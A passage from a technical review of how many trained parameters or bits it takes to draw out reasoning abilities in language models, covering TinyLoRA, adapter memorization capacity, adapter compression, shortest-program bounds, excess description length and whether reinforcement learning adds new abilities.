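A count that falls as models get larger might mean that larger models have more latent ability. It might also mean that each trained number has a larger effect in a larger model, since one shared number in TinyLoRA changes every matrix in its group, and those matrices are bigger. Comparing models of different sizes can't separate these explanations without further tests, but comparing tasks within one model avoids the problem.

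Morris and colleagues also estimate that Qwen models need about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models to perform equally well. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B scored 94.7% with 13 trained parameters and nearly 82% with one, about 5 points above its untrained score. Llama reached 85% with around 500 parameters and barely improved with fewer than five, even though full fine-tuning took it to a similar ceiling. Among the 3-billion-parameter versions, Qwen scored 74% and Llama 60% with 100 trained parameters.

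These comparisons use absolute scores, which depend on both how readily a model responds to training and how well it did beforehand. Morris and colleagues suggest that differences in architecture or pre-training may explain the contrast, and they cite evidence that Qwen may have seen similar problems during pre-training. If so, its low count may partly reflect familiarity with the benchmark, which would make it weaker evidence about general mathematical ability.

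### How the target changes the ranking

The main table in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* covers three Qwen2.5 models, trained with RL on 8,523 hard mathematics problems and tested on six benchmarks. One of the models, 7B-Math, is specialized for mathematics. The scores below are averages over the benchmarks, and "none" means that no tested size, including full fine-tuning, reached the target.

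| | 3B-Instruct | 7B-Instruct | 7B-Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained score | 32.7 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| Fully fine-tuned score | 48.0 | 55.2 | 59.5 |
| Score needed for 80% of the gap | 44.9 | 52.2 | 55.0 |
| Smallest tested size for 80% of the gap | 252 | 196 | over 100,352 |
| Smallest tested size for a score of 40 | 252 | 0 | 196 |
| Smallest tested size for a score of 50 | none | 13 | 392 |

For 7B-Instruct, the gap is 55.2 − 40.3 = 14.9, and 80% of that is 11.9, so the target is 40.3 + 11.9 = 52.2. Training 49 parameters gave 49.6 and training 196 gave 53.2, so the count is 196. The 3B model reaches 80% with 252. By this measure, 7B-Math looks furthest from its ability, since even 100,352 parameters recovered only 79.8% of its gap.

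The models rank differently when the target is a fixed score of 50. 7B-Instruct needs 13 trained parameters and 7B-Math needs 392, while the 3B model reaches only 48.0 even with full fine-tuning. Only 7B-Math could reach a target of 56, and only with full fine-tuning.

The recovered gap measures each model against its own starting score and its own ceiling. 7B-Math has the highest ceiling, so recovering 80% of its gap means scoring 55.0, almost as high as 7B-Instruct scores with full fine-tuning. The 3B model has to reach only 44.9, less than 5 points above where 7B-Instruct starts. A low parameter count for the recovered gap therefore shows that a small change can achieve most of the improvement from full training, even if that improvement is modest. For questions about danger, a fixed level of performance is usually the more relevant target, because a weak model that has recovered 80% of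 a small gap may still be unable to do anything harmful.

Several of these counts depend on tiny margins. The 3B model passed the 80% mark at 252 parameters by about a tenth of a point, and 7B-Math missed it at 100,352 by less than that. One of the six benchmarks, AIME24, has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer moves the six-benchmark average by more than half a point. Leaving AIME24 out lowers the 80% count for 7B-Math from more than 100,352 to 6,272 and raises the 3B model's from 252 to 504. The count for 7B-Instruct stays at 196.

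The count of 13 for a score of 50 is just as fragile. With 13 parameters, 7B-Instruct averaged 50.1, but with 49 it averaged 49.6. More parameters shouldn't make a well-trained model worse, so the drop is probably noise.

The difference between 196 and 252 may also mean very little. Both counts come from the same TinyLoRA setting, which trains one number per matrix, and the 3B model's count is higher because it has more layers. Fitting the logistic curve to all six trained sizes puts the 80% count for 7B-Instruct at about 90. For the 3B model, the fit gives about 350 if it minimizes errors in the recovered gap and about 1,800 if it minimizes errors in the log-odds. From 252 parameters upwards, this model's recovery fluctuates between 80% and 93%, so a smooth curve rising to 100% fits it poorly. The data support a lower count for the larger model but don't establish how much lower.

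### Replication and other kinds of task

Morris and colleagues limit their claim to mathematics and leave open whether it extends to fields such as science or creative writing. Their method also needs an automatic check of each answer. For a task without one, an evaluator may have to use SFT instead, which alone could make the parameter count hundreds of times larger.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds* applies TinyLoRA beyond mathematics. Using Qwen3.5-4B, it trained students for mathematics, programming, general knowledge and text-to-SQL, where the model turns a question into a database query and can run trial queries first. Each student had 3,984 trained numbers, 16 in each of 249 matrices. The students kept 84–97% of the accuracy of teachers trained with rank-64 LoRA. The paper also proves, with 95% confidence, that accuracy on new problems of the same kind exceeds the untrained model's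 by 9 to 51 points, depending on the domain.

The 84–97% is a share of the teacher's accuracy, so it includes what the untrained model could already do. If a teacher improved from 60% to 70%, an untrained student would already have 86% of the teacher's accuracy. The proven gains over the untrained model are better evidence that the small adapters had a substantial effect. Part of those gains probably came from learning the required format, because the general-knowledge task accepted only answers in a box and the SQL task required special tags.

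The main experiments used one adapter size in all four domains, so 3,984 parameters is an upper bound and could be far from the minimum. After training, the researchers rounded each parameter to one of five values. For programming and general knowledge, more than 80% of the parameters ended up at a single value close to zero. This suggests that a few hundred parameters might have been enough, although only a sweep could confirm it.

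Some of the students' gains also transferred to other domains. The student trained on mathematics improved on all three others, and its guaranteed accuracy on general knowledge was 25.9 points above the untrained model's. The paper attributes this to widely transferable reasoning learned from mathematics. But the mathematics and general-knowledge tasks both required boxed answers, so some of the improvement may come from the same formatting habit. A parameter count measured on one task can therefore include changes that would help on many.

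*Bits That Count* covers a wider range of tasks, including reading comprehension, science questions and instruction following, but it measures the information a model takes from training instead of sweeping for the smallest number of parameters.

*TinyLoRA Public Research Pack* (Krishnamachari) provides code for repeating the original experiment, with a learning-rate sweep at exactly 13 parameters. Its RL algorithm is simpler than the original's, and it scales the adapter differently in some settings. The quick version trains on 64 problems, tests on 64 and limits each answer to 128 tokens. With so few test problems, one correct answer moves the score by 1.6 points, and the token limit would cut off many longer solutions, so this version can check that the code works but not whether 13 parameters give 91%. A second configuration uses the full dataset and the original 4,096-token limit, and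 needs far more computing power.

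## Converting parameters into bits

A parameter count weights every trained number equally, however much each contributes, so counts from different methods are hard to compare. In a coin-flip experiment, Genewein and colleagues used a soft prompt of 768 numbers to convey a single quantity, the bias of a coin. Morris and colleagues used 13 numbers to raise a model's score on school mathematics by 15 points. The first count is 59 times the second, but conveying the coin's bias is unlikely to have taken 59 times as much information.

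Bits offer a common unit, and the simplest conversion multiplies the parameter count by the space each parameter takes on disk, usually 16 bits. The 13 parameters then take 208 bits, or 26 bytes. But 16 bits is a hardware convention, and much coarser numbers may work as well. *BQ-LoRA* (2026) describes adapters in which the model uses only the sign of each parameter, which takes one bit, and one learned scale per layer. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the training loss of these adapters levelled off about 0.16 nats (0.23 bits) above that of ordinary 16-bit adapters, yet they did better on the test.

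Precision may matter more when there are very few parameters. With updates of under a kilobyte on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, Morris and colleagues were surprised to find that 32-bit numbers gave the best score for a given number of bytes, even though only half as many fit as with 16-bit numbers. This is possibly because training moves each parameter in small steps, which a 16-bit format can round away. If so, the extra bits might be unnecessary once training is done.

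### How much an adapter can store

To find out how much a trained parameter can hold, Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, trained adapters to memorize noise. Each training sequence has 64 tokens, picked at random from a list of 2,048. Naming one token takes $\log_2 2048 = 11$ bits, so a sequence takes 704. No knowledge of language helps to predict it, and no sequence gives a clue to another. If the adapted model can encode a training sequence in fewer than 704 bits, the saving must be information that the adapter stored during training:

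$$m(x) = \max\big(0,\; 704 - \ell(x)\big), \qquad \ell(x) = -\log_2 p(x)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability the adapted model gives to the sequence $x$. If the model gives each correct token a probability of one half, the sequence takes 64 bits to encode and the adapter has memorized 640 bits. As a check, the researchers scored 1,024 random sequences not in the training data, and the average saving was always below 0.25 bits per sequence.

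An adapter's capacity is the largest total it reaches as the dataset grows. One adapter with 38,400 parameters stored 109,000 bits of a dataset of 436 sequences. With four times as many sequences, it stored 121,000, so it was close to full. These are the capacities per parameter on a small frozen model with 2.2 million weights, after 256,000 training steps:

| What training changed | Trained parameters | Bits per parameter |
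|---|---|---|
| All weights | 2,215,488 | 3.95 |
| LoRA on all matrices, rank 16 | 196,608 | 3.40 |
| LoRA on MLP matrices, rank 5 | 38,400 | 3.06 |
| LoRA on all matrices, rank 3 | 36,864 | 2.99 |
| LoRA on all matrices, rank 1 | 12,288 | 2.39 |
| LoRA on attention matrices, rank 8 | 36,864 | 2.03 |
| Soft prompt of 190 vectors | 36,480 | 0.19 |

The soft prompt stored about ten random sequences' worth of information, while a LoRA adapter of nearly the same size stored more than 150 sequences' worth. At these rates, the 16-token soft prompt for the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, which has 16,384 parameters, could hold about 3,100 bits. A LoRA adapter would need only 900 to 1,600 parameters to hold that much. The true gap may be smaller, because the soft-prompt figure comes from a single run and the measure ignores sequences the model has only partly learned. Even so, a large parameter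 count for a soft prompt and a small one for LoRA could represent the same amount of information.

Storage also depended on where the adapter was placed. An adapter on the MLP matrices stored 1.5 times as much per parameter as one of almost equal size on the attention matrices. Tan and colleagues suggest this is because an MLP adapter changes the activations at a position directly, whereas an attention adapter works through averages over earlier positions. The difference was larger on Qwen2.5-0.5B, at 2.27 bits per parameter against 0.53. But the attention adapter there stored nothing when the learning rate was three times higher, so better tuning might narrow the gap. Thinking Machines found the same ordering on ordinary training data, so the effect is probably not specific to random tokens.

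All these figures are lower bounds on capacity. For the LoRA adapters, measured capacity was 14–34% lower after 16,000 training steps than after 256,000, when it was still rising slowly. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, training a rank-1 adapter four times as long raised its measured capacity from 2.22 to 2.53 bits per parameter. High capacity also does not indicate latent ability, since adapters on an untrained random network can store about as much.

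### Compressing a finished adapter

An adapter rarely needs all its capacity for one task. David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026), in *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, measure how much it does need by training a LoRA adapter once, compressing it to files of different sizes, and loading each file back into the frozen model. For a file that takes $r$ bits per adapter number, the retained gain is

$$\text{Retain}(r) = \frac{L_0 - L_r}{L_0 - L_{\text{raw}}}$$

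where $L_0$ is the frozen model's loss on held-out data, $L_{\text{raw}}$ the loss with the uncompressed adapter, and $L_r$ the loss with the compressed one. This resembles the recovered gap, but it compares the small change with the original adapter instead of with full fine-tuning. The behavioural rate $R^\star$ is the smallest $r$ that retains a chosen share of the gain, normally 90%.

The estimated number of bits depends heavily on the compression method. At about one bit per number, simple uniform rounding preserved 86% of a Mistral model's gain on GSM8K. A more complex method preserved only 3%, even though it reproduced the adapter's numbers slightly more accurately. It saved space by deleting whole rows, which added little numerical error but greatly affected the model's behaviour. Testing only the second method would have led to the conclusion that the task needed many more bits.

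The rate also depends on the model. David and colleagues fine-tuned seven frozen models on the same three datasets, and the order of the datasets, from fewest bits to most, changed from model to model. Within one model, they could rank the rates well using gradients computed before training, but this did not carry over reliably to new models. The number of bits a dataset adds therefore depends on what the model can already do with it, as one would expect if fine-tuning partly draws on latent ability.

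More bits can make an update worse. Another experiment paired each mathematics problem and its correct final answer with the worked reasoning from a different problem. Training on this mixture cut Qwen2.5-7B's GSM8K score from 77.6% to 23.7%. Compressing the damaged adapter raised the score to 82.9%, above the starting point. With only the adapter's strongest direction kept, the model scored 81.4% at one bit per number and 39.6% at 16 bits. Most of this recovery came from shrinking the update, since scaling down the 16-bit version had much the same effect.

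They also compressed adapters of several ranks to the same final size, a single direction stored at one bit per number. The adapters that started with a higher rank recovered more. If this holds for ordinary training data too, a sweep that trains only small adapters can miss small updates that work, because the best way to find them may be to train a larger adapter and compress it.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* gives the most complete bit count for TinyLoRA, because its guarantees depend on the exact length of the update. Each of its four adapters has 3,984 trained parameters, which would take 63,744 bits at 16 bits each. The researchers rounded each parameter to one of five levels, used a code that gives common levels shorter labels, and added 80 bits to record the levels' values. They added another 4 bits to record the number of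 levels, because they had tried ten options and kept the best. Although the adapters have the same number of parameters, the totals were 3,426 bits for programming, 3,710 for general knowledge, 7,726 for mathematics and 7,987 for database queries.

The random matrices that TinyLoRA mixes add no bits to the count, because the researchers generated them all from one seed fixed in advance. If they had tried many seeds and kept the best, they would have had to count the bits needed to identify that seed.

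### The 13-parameter update in bits

At the LoRA rates of 2.0 to 3.4 bits per parameter, 13 parameters would hold 26 to 44 bits. Twenty-six bits are enough to pick one update out of about 67 million.

This is a rough guess, because the smallest adapter that Tan and colleagues measured had 12,288 parameters, almost a thousand times as many. Their largest model had 1.5 billion weights, and they did not test TinyLoRA, in which one number can change sixteen matrices at once. Capacity per parameter fell as the rank fell, so the rate for a tiny adapter might be even lower. But 32-bit numbers have an advantage in tiny updates, which suggests that each number may carry more information when there are few of them.

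The five-level code would not reduce the update to 26 bits either. It would need up to 30 bits for the 13 levels and another 84 for the level values and the choice of code, or 114 in total. Rounding this coarsely might also lower the score. A safe upper bound for the update is 208 bits, given the code that applies it.

Thinking Machines estimates that RL provides one bit per attempt. At that rate, the roughly 90,000 attempts in the GSM8K run could have supplied over 400 times as many bits as the finished update can hold, so most of the reward signal must have been redundant or unused.

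Choosing the best of several runs can also add information about the task. Keeping the best of seven learning rates can add up to $\log_2 7 = 2.8$ bits, and keeping the best of 21 runs (seven rates with three seeds each) can add up to 4.4. Morris and colleagues averaged over seeds, so only the choice of learning rate counts in their case. The learning rate isn't needed to rebuild the model, because the 13 saved numbers already reflect it, but a seed that generates the random matrices is needed, because the numbers are useless without it.

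In an extreme case, selection alone could unlock the capability. Suppose someone generates a million random updates, tests each one and keeps the best. The number of trained parameters is zero, but identifying the best update takes about 20 bits.

### What SFT and RL store

Morris and colleagues suspect that SFT makes a model absorb more incidental detail than RL does, and Tan and colleagues provide some evidence on this question. They trained the same LoRA adapter, with 2.2 million parameters, on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with each method. For RL they used GRPO, as Morris's group did.

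The model was trained on 2,000 three-digit addition problems, with three passes through them. Before training, it got 77% of new problems right. SFT raised this to between 93.5% and 96.0%, and RL to 94.0%. For each correct answer, the researchers computed how many bits shorter its encoding had become after training. The reduction on new problems reflects skill at addition, so they subtracted it from the reduction on the training problems. The difference is information about the particular training examples.

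The difference was 215 bits for SFT and 113 for RL. Some of this could have arisen because the training problems happened to be easier to learn than the new ones. To correct for this, the researchers trained control adapters on a separate set of additions and measured the same difference, which was 22 bits for SFT and 55 for RL. After subtraction, SFT had stored about 193 bits specific to its examples and RL about 57, so SFT stored roughly three times as much at about the same accuracy. With three seeds per condition and a spread of 36 bits among the SFT controls, the ratio could easily be two or five. The learning rate was also ten times higher for SFT, following standard practice for each method, and this may account for part of the difference.

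Both amounts are tiny for an adapter that could hold millions of bits, but 193 bits is over four times the upper estimate for 13 parameters. If SFT on GSM8K involves a similar amount of incidental detail, a very small adapter would have little room left for what improves the score. GSM8K probably involves more, since its training answers are whole worked solutions.

RL's 57 bits also qualify the idea that a reward can teach at most one bit per attempt. The model often produced the right sum by itself, and rewarding an answer reinforces all of its digits. RL can't reinforce an answer that the model never produces. To show this, the researchers planted secret codes in a second task, which otherwise only required the model to read an answer out of the prompt. SFT stored 92% of the information in two-digit codes and 60% in eight-digit codes, while RL stored none of either.

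Under RL, the model made 1,536 attempts at a two-digit code that appeared 64 times in the training set, and at most ten were right. It never got an eight-digit code right. RL can hardly insert an arbitrary fact that the model would not have produced anyway, so a low parameter count under RL is somewhat better evidence of latent ability than a low count under SFT.

### The shortest program

A saved adapter does nothing until some code loads it and runs the model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count both in $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$, the length of the shortest program that gets a model with weights $\theta$ to a score of $\delta$ on task $T$. No algorithm can compute it in general, because one possible task is to print a particular string, and the length of the shortest program that does so is the string's Kolmogorov complexity, which mathematicians have long known to be uncomputable. An adapter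 that reaches the score does give an upper bound, however. If it has $k$ numbers of $b$ bits each,

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) \le b\,k + c$$

where $c$ is the length of the code. A minimal parameter count is therefore one way to bound the length of the shortest program.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues write their programs in Python and do not count the standard libraries their programs load. In theory, the choice of programming language changes program lengths by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can matter for short programs. Their scripts take between 2,080 and 8,376 bits, so even the shortest is ten times as long as the 13-parameter update, which takes 208 bits. When two tasks use the same script, its length cancels out of the comparison.

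They build programs in three ways, and each does best over a different range of lengths.

The shortest successful programs contain a compressed prompt. The prompt is a few worked examples, sometimes with an explanation of the task, and the program puts it before every question. The compression uses the model's predictions, so text that the model predicts well takes up very little space.

At middle program lengths, storing compressed training data works better. As in the online code for probes, the program unpacks a batch of examples, trains the model on it, and uses the updated model to unpack the next batch. Computing time doesn't count toward its length, so a short program can take hours to run.

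Programs that store adapter weights outperform those that store prompts or training data only at the longest lengths. Their designers used ordinary LoRA with 16-bit numbers and Bayesian-LoRA, a variant that learns how many directions and how much precision each matrix needs. They did not try anything as small as TinyLoRA, which might have been competitive at much shorter lengths.

The programs can be very short. On GSM8K, the pre-trained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without adaptation, and a program of 4,358 bits raised the largest, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. If that program was a prompt, as its length suggests, its script took up 3,704 bits and the compressed prompt 654. In translation from English to French, 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. Raising Olmo3-32B's GSM8K score by another six points, to 78.4%, took a program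 of about 1.2 million bits, which is 275 times as long and the size of an ordinary image file. Programs much longer than that added little.

An adapter's size can greatly overstate the information in it. Rank-1 LoRA on every matrix of Qwen2.5-7B has about 2.5 million parameters, or 40 million bits at 16 bits each. TinyLoRA got most of the improvement on GSM8K from the same model with 208 bits, almost 200,000 times fewer. Vergara-Browne and colleagues make a similar point about a method that compresses the changes from full fine-tuning to about one bit per weight. For their smallest model, the compressed changes would still take 3 billion bits, whereas storing the mathematics training data and repeating the training would take about 30 million.

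An evaluator who has only a parameter count should also try a prompt and a small training set, since either may give a tighter bound. An attempt to beat all three kinds of program by storing some training data together with a few trained weights did not clearly succeed. The existing bounds may be fairly tight, or this combination may have been a poor one.

In principle, program length could also measure how much a model contributes to a task, as the difference between $C(T_\delta)$, the length of the shortest program that works without any model, and $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$. But nobody knows how to find a short program that solves word problems without a language model, so this difference can't yet be measured in practice.

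### Pre-trained and post-trained checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model from some point in its training. Vergara-Browne and colleagues compared checkpoints of Olmo3-7B and the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 taken before any training, after pre-training and after post-training. Post-training is the later rounds of training that turn a pre-trained model into an assistant.

On GSM8K, no program got the untrained Olmo3-7B above 1.1%. The pre-trained checkpoint reached 67.6% with about 5 million bits, but was still far below that at 100,000 bits. For the post-trained checkpoint, making the program longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference. The pattern was similar for instruction following, where the pre-trained checkpoint needed about 25 million bits.

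SmolLM3 is a more extreme case. Its pre-trained checkpoint needed a program of about 50 billion bits, roughly enough to store all of the model's weights again, to reach its best GSM8K score of 58.4%. After post-training, the best score was 82.8%. The program length needed for the best score is unreliable evidence, because gaining the last fraction of a point can multiply it many times over. The whole curve of score against program length is better evidence, and it shows that post-training lets far shorter programs perform well.

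Morris and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a post-trained model that already solved at least three-quarters of the problems. Their 13 parameters, or 208 bits, cover only the improvement from there to the target score. They leave out whatever Qwen's developers added between pre-training and release, which for a model like Olmo3-7B could be millions of bits. Counts for pre-trained and post-trained checkpoints therefore measure different things, even when the architecture, task and target score are the same.

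Post-training may have shortened the programs by bringing out what the models learned in pre-training, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues interpret the result. But they also report that the post-training data for both models included training material for GSM8K and the instruction-following test, so the weights may now store some of the bits that the programs previously had to supply.

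## Telling an ability brought out from an ability taught

Program length does not show whether post-training brought out an ability Olmo3-7B already had or taught it a new one. Scores don't show this either, because elicitation and teaching can both raise a score from the same starting value to the same final value. Donoway and colleagues add that loss curves and the number of training examples do not cleanly separate the two, because more data can improve the model in both cases. They propose using excess description length (EDL) to measure how much information the data had to supply.

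### From losses to bits

Before training on example $i$, the model gives the correct label $y_i$ some probability, and encoding the label takes $-\log_2$ of that probability in bits. The sum over the first pass through the data is

$$\text{MDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 p_{\theta_{i-1}}(y_i \mid x_i)$$

where $\theta_{i-1}$ stands for the model's parameters after training on the first $i-1$ examples. This is the same online code that Voita and Titov used for probes, except that the language model itself makes the predictions and learns from the labels.

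Some of those bits never become knowledge. If the labels are partly unpredictable, even the finished model needs a few bits for each new one. EDL subtracts that remainder:

$$\text{EDL} = \text{MDL} - n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the final parameters and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the average number of bits the final model needs per label on new examples. More training passes don't add to the MDL, because a receiver who already has the labels can repeat the training. If those passes lower $L_{\text{test}}$, EDL rises.

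Suppose models A and B both start 1.5 bits per label above the same final loss. Model A closes the gap in ten equal steps, so its excess loss on successive labels is 1.5, 1.35, 1.2 and so on down to 0.15, for a total of 8.25 bits. Model B closes it in 10,000 equal steps, with an average excess loss of 0.75 bits per label, for a total of about 7,500 bits. The two models improve by the same amount, but B takes about 900 times as much information from its data.

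Once A has closed the gap, its loss on each further label equals the final loss, so further labels add nothing to EDL. The next table shows EDL for training sets of different sizes, with one pass through each. If a run stops before the gap closes, the final loss is the loss when the run stops.

| Training examples | A: total bits | A: bits per example | B: total bits | B: bits per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
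| 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.00015 | 0.00015 |
| 10 | 8.25 | 0.83 | 0.008 | 0.0008 |
| 1,000 | 8.25 | 0.008 | 75 | 0.075 |
| 10,000 | 8.25 | 0.0008 | 7,501 | 0.75 |
| 100,000 | 8.25 | 0.00008 | 7,501 | 0.075 |

Between 10 and 10,000 examples, A's EDL per example falls while B's rises.

### Toy models

Donoway and colleagues use several simple cases to show how to interpret the number. In one, each label is drawn at random from four equally likely options, so each takes 2 bits to encode and 1,000 labels take 2,000 bits. A model can memorize all of them and still need 2 bits for each new label, so the EDL is 2,000 − 2,000 = 0. Tan and colleagues filled adapters with random tokens in their storage experiments, but EDL counts only information that helps with new examples.

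In another case, the model already has several candidate rules, and the labels show which one applies. Say there are eight equally likely rules for a yes-or-no question, and only one of them gives "yes" for a particular input. The model then gives "yes" a probability of 1/8. If the label is "yes", the loss is 3 bits and only that rule remains. If the label is "no", the loss is 0.19 bits and only that rule is eliminated. The average loss is 0.54 bits.

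The paper overstates this point by claiming that the average information a label gives about the rule (their mutual information) can far exceed the label's entropy, which is mathematically impossible. A yes-or-no label can give at most 1 bit on average, although a surprising one can give more. The paper's conclusion about elicitation doesn't depend on this error. Three bits of information about which rule is correct improve the model's predictions on every later problem where the possible rules give different answers, so a little information can produce a large gain. Labels in language-model training are also usually whole answers, which can carry far more than 1 bit.

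Teaching looks different when a task has many parts. Suppose it consists of $K$ separate facts, each example shows one at random, and knowing a fact saves $\Delta$ bits whenever it comes up. The expected EDL per example is then

$$\Delta\,\frac{1 - e^{-u} - u\,e^{-u}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{n}{K}$$

Here $u$ is the average number of examples per fact. With 100 facts worth 1 bit each, this gives 0.05 bits per example after 10 examples, 0.30 after 179 and 0.10 after 1,000. The value starts low because a model trained on only ten examples still predicts nearly every new example badly, so its final loss is barely below its loss during training. It peaks at about $u = 1.79$, when training has covered about 83% of the facts. It then falls because most further examples repeat facts already covered.

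EDL can also miss an ability that affects only a few inputs. A rule that saves 1 bit on 2% of inputs lowers the average loss by 0.02 bits. A low EDL is therefore little reassurance about a dangerous skill that rarely comes up in the test data.

### What the theorems assume

The main theorem states that EDL is never negative on average. It assumes that the training and test examples are independent draws from the same distribution, and that no training step raises the expected loss on new examples. Too high a learning rate can violate the second assumption, and so can training long after the model starts to overfit. A clearly negative EDL is then a sign that training made the model worse at the task.

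A second result splits the total improvement in two:

$$L(\theta_0) - L(\theta^*) = \big(L(\theta_0) - \bar L\big) + \frac{\text{EDL}}{n}$$

where $L(\theta_0)$ is the loss before training, $\bar L$ is the average loss over the first pass, and all the quantities are expected values. Since $\bar L$ is no higher than the starting loss under the same assumptions, EDL per example is a lower bound on the improvement, though the paper introduces it as an upper bound. For model A after ten examples, it accounts for 0.83 of the 1.5 bits.

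Small values of EDL are hard to measure. Donoway and colleagues show that the standard deviation of EDL grows with the square root of the number of examples. If losses on individual labels vary by about 1 bit, the total over 10,000 labels varies by about 100 bits, which would hide model A's 8 bits. An error of 0.01 bits in the test loss would shift EDL by another 100 bits, because the formula multiplies that loss by $n$. An experimenter who expects elicitation should therefore measure EDL on small training sets.

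EDL also depends on the training algorithm. If a low learning rate makes model A take 100 examples to close its gap instead of 10, its EDL rises from 8 bits to 76, although its ability at the start was the same. Batch size has a similar effect, because the definition counts every label in a batch at the loss before the update. With batches of 32, the first batch counts 1.5 bits for each label, or 48 bits in total, before model A learns anything. The paper calls this dependence a feature, since some algorithms extract information more efficiently than others, and recommends keeping the algorithm fixed in comparisons. But a fixed learning rate may suit one model better than another, so a large EDL could reflect poor tuning rather than a missing ability.

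The theory covers supervised fine-tuning only. It gives no EDL for the RL run that produced the 13-parameter result.

### Testing the signatures

*Bits That Count*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, reports the experiments behind this theory. Donoway designed and ran them, and the January 2026 theory paper previews the main results. The previewed experiments test Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B on arithmetic and reasoning. TinyStories is a collection of very simple children's stories, so a model trained on it would suit an experimenter who wants a model that has never learned arithmetic.

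As the training set grew, EDL per token fell steadily in elicitation but rose at first in teaching. EDL dropped to nearly zero when the experimenters shuffled the labels. *Bits That Count* reports that elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough for a model to reach a large fraction of its maximum score.

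Comparing different tasks can't rule out that the "elicited" ones were simply easier. In a more convincing experiment, the researchers taught the model a relevant skill, such as multiplication written with operator symbols, before introducing the target task. The target task then showed the signature of elicitation instead of teaching. According to Donoway and colleagues, this lowered the "information thresholds" by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. This ambiguous phrase most naturally means the information needed to learn the task, but elsewhere the paper describes the same kind of intervention as shifting the capacity of adapters, measured in bits per parameter, by more than a factor of ten.

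This is good evidence that prior knowledge causes the difference in signatures. It is less useful as a scale for abilities that models pick up in pre-training, because the researchers had just taught the skill in a form they chose. A model may reuse such a skill more easily than one it learned from scattered examples among trillions of words.

### Why elicitation has the lower limit per parameter

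Donoway and colleagues divided EDL by the number of trainable parameters and looked for the point where small adapters such as LoRA fall behind full fine-tuning. This happened above about 1 bit per parameter in teaching, but at only 0.01 to 0.1 in elicitation. The result seems backwards at first, because if elicitation is easier, one might expect adapters to handle more bits per parameter before they fall behind.

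But the limit is a ratio of bits to parameters, and elicitation involves far fewer bits in total. Dividing the EDL by the limit gives the adapter size needed to keep up with full fine-tuning. Model A's 8 bits would require 80 parameters at a limit of 0.1, or 800 at a limit of 0.01. Model B's 7,500 bits would require about 7,500 parameters at a limit of 1. Model A therefore needs more parameters per bit but far fewer in total.

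Lack of storage can't explain the low limit, because an adapter at the elicitation limit uses at most a twentieth of its capacity, judging by the LoRA capacities that Tan and colleagues measured. A more likely explanation is that very small adapters can't make the right change. If there are only 8 bits to learn, the ratio reaches 1 at eight parameters, which may be too few to change the model in any useful way. This is a conjecture, and the paper leaves the theoretical basis for the limits open.

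The elicitation limit is rarely a concern for ordinary adapters. A rank-1 LoRA on Qwen2.5-7B has 2.5 million parameters and would reach the limit only after absorbing 25,000 to 250,000 bits.

A low EDL does not guarantee a low minimal parameter count. If a model's prior knowledge cut the information a task needs by a factor of 10 but also lowered the limit on information per parameter by a factor of 100, the task would require ten times as many parameters as before. Only a sweep over adapter sizes can show whether a given task with a low EDL also needs few parameters.

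### A difference of degree

Model A's EDL per example rises before it falls, from 0.15 bits with one example to 0.83 with ten. Model B's curve has the same shape, stretched over a thousand times as many examples. An experimenter whose smallest training set had 50 examples would see only the fall in model A's curve and call it elicitation. The contrast between a steady fall and an initial rise is therefore weak evidence that elicitation and teaching are different in kind.

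Partial knowledge makes the two cases even harder to tell apart. In the toy task with 100 facts, a model that already knows 90 has ten left to learn. Each missing fact contributes to EDL independently, so the curve has the same shape and still peaks at 179 examples, but it is only a tenth as high as for a model that knows none of the facts. The shape would suggest teaching, even though the model started with nine-tenths of the ability. The curve's height better indicates how much was missing.

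Evidence from fine-tuning on real facts also points to a continuum. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) trained models to match terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a medical vocabulary, with their identifiers, and treated learning as a rate instead of a yes-or-no outcome. The strongest predictor of how fast a model learned a pair was latent knowledge, defined as information in the pre-trained model that doesn't reliably come out when the model always picks its most probable answer. The paper's explanation is that training can strengthen an existing weak association instead of building one from scratch. Identifiers are arbitrary codes, so the result may not extend to skills such as planning or proof. Still, it is hard to say how weak an association must be before strengthening it counts as teaching.

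### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

The same question comes up in a debate about RL. RL rewards only what the model itself writes, so it may just increase how often the model gives answers it could already give occasionally.

Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is right. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of solving it is

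$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that is right 1% of the time on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts. If RL raises pass@1 from 1% to 50%, pass@256 rises only from 92% to nearly 100%. Someone who sees only pass@1 might conclude that the model has learned to solve the problem.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that RL-trained models did better than their base models with few attempts, but worse when the number of attempts, $k$, was large. This held across several model families, RL algorithms and kinds of task, including mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The base models could also already generate the reasoning that the trained models produced. The study concludes that RL, as then practised, did not extend models' reasoning beyond what their base models could do. Distillation, in which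 a model trains on a stronger model's solutions, could add new patterns of reasoning.

A base model can outperform its RL-trained version at large $k$ because RL narrows what the model tries. If the base model solves a problem in 1% of attempts and RL reduces that rate to zero, pass@1 falls by one percentage point, but pass@256 falls by about 92 points.

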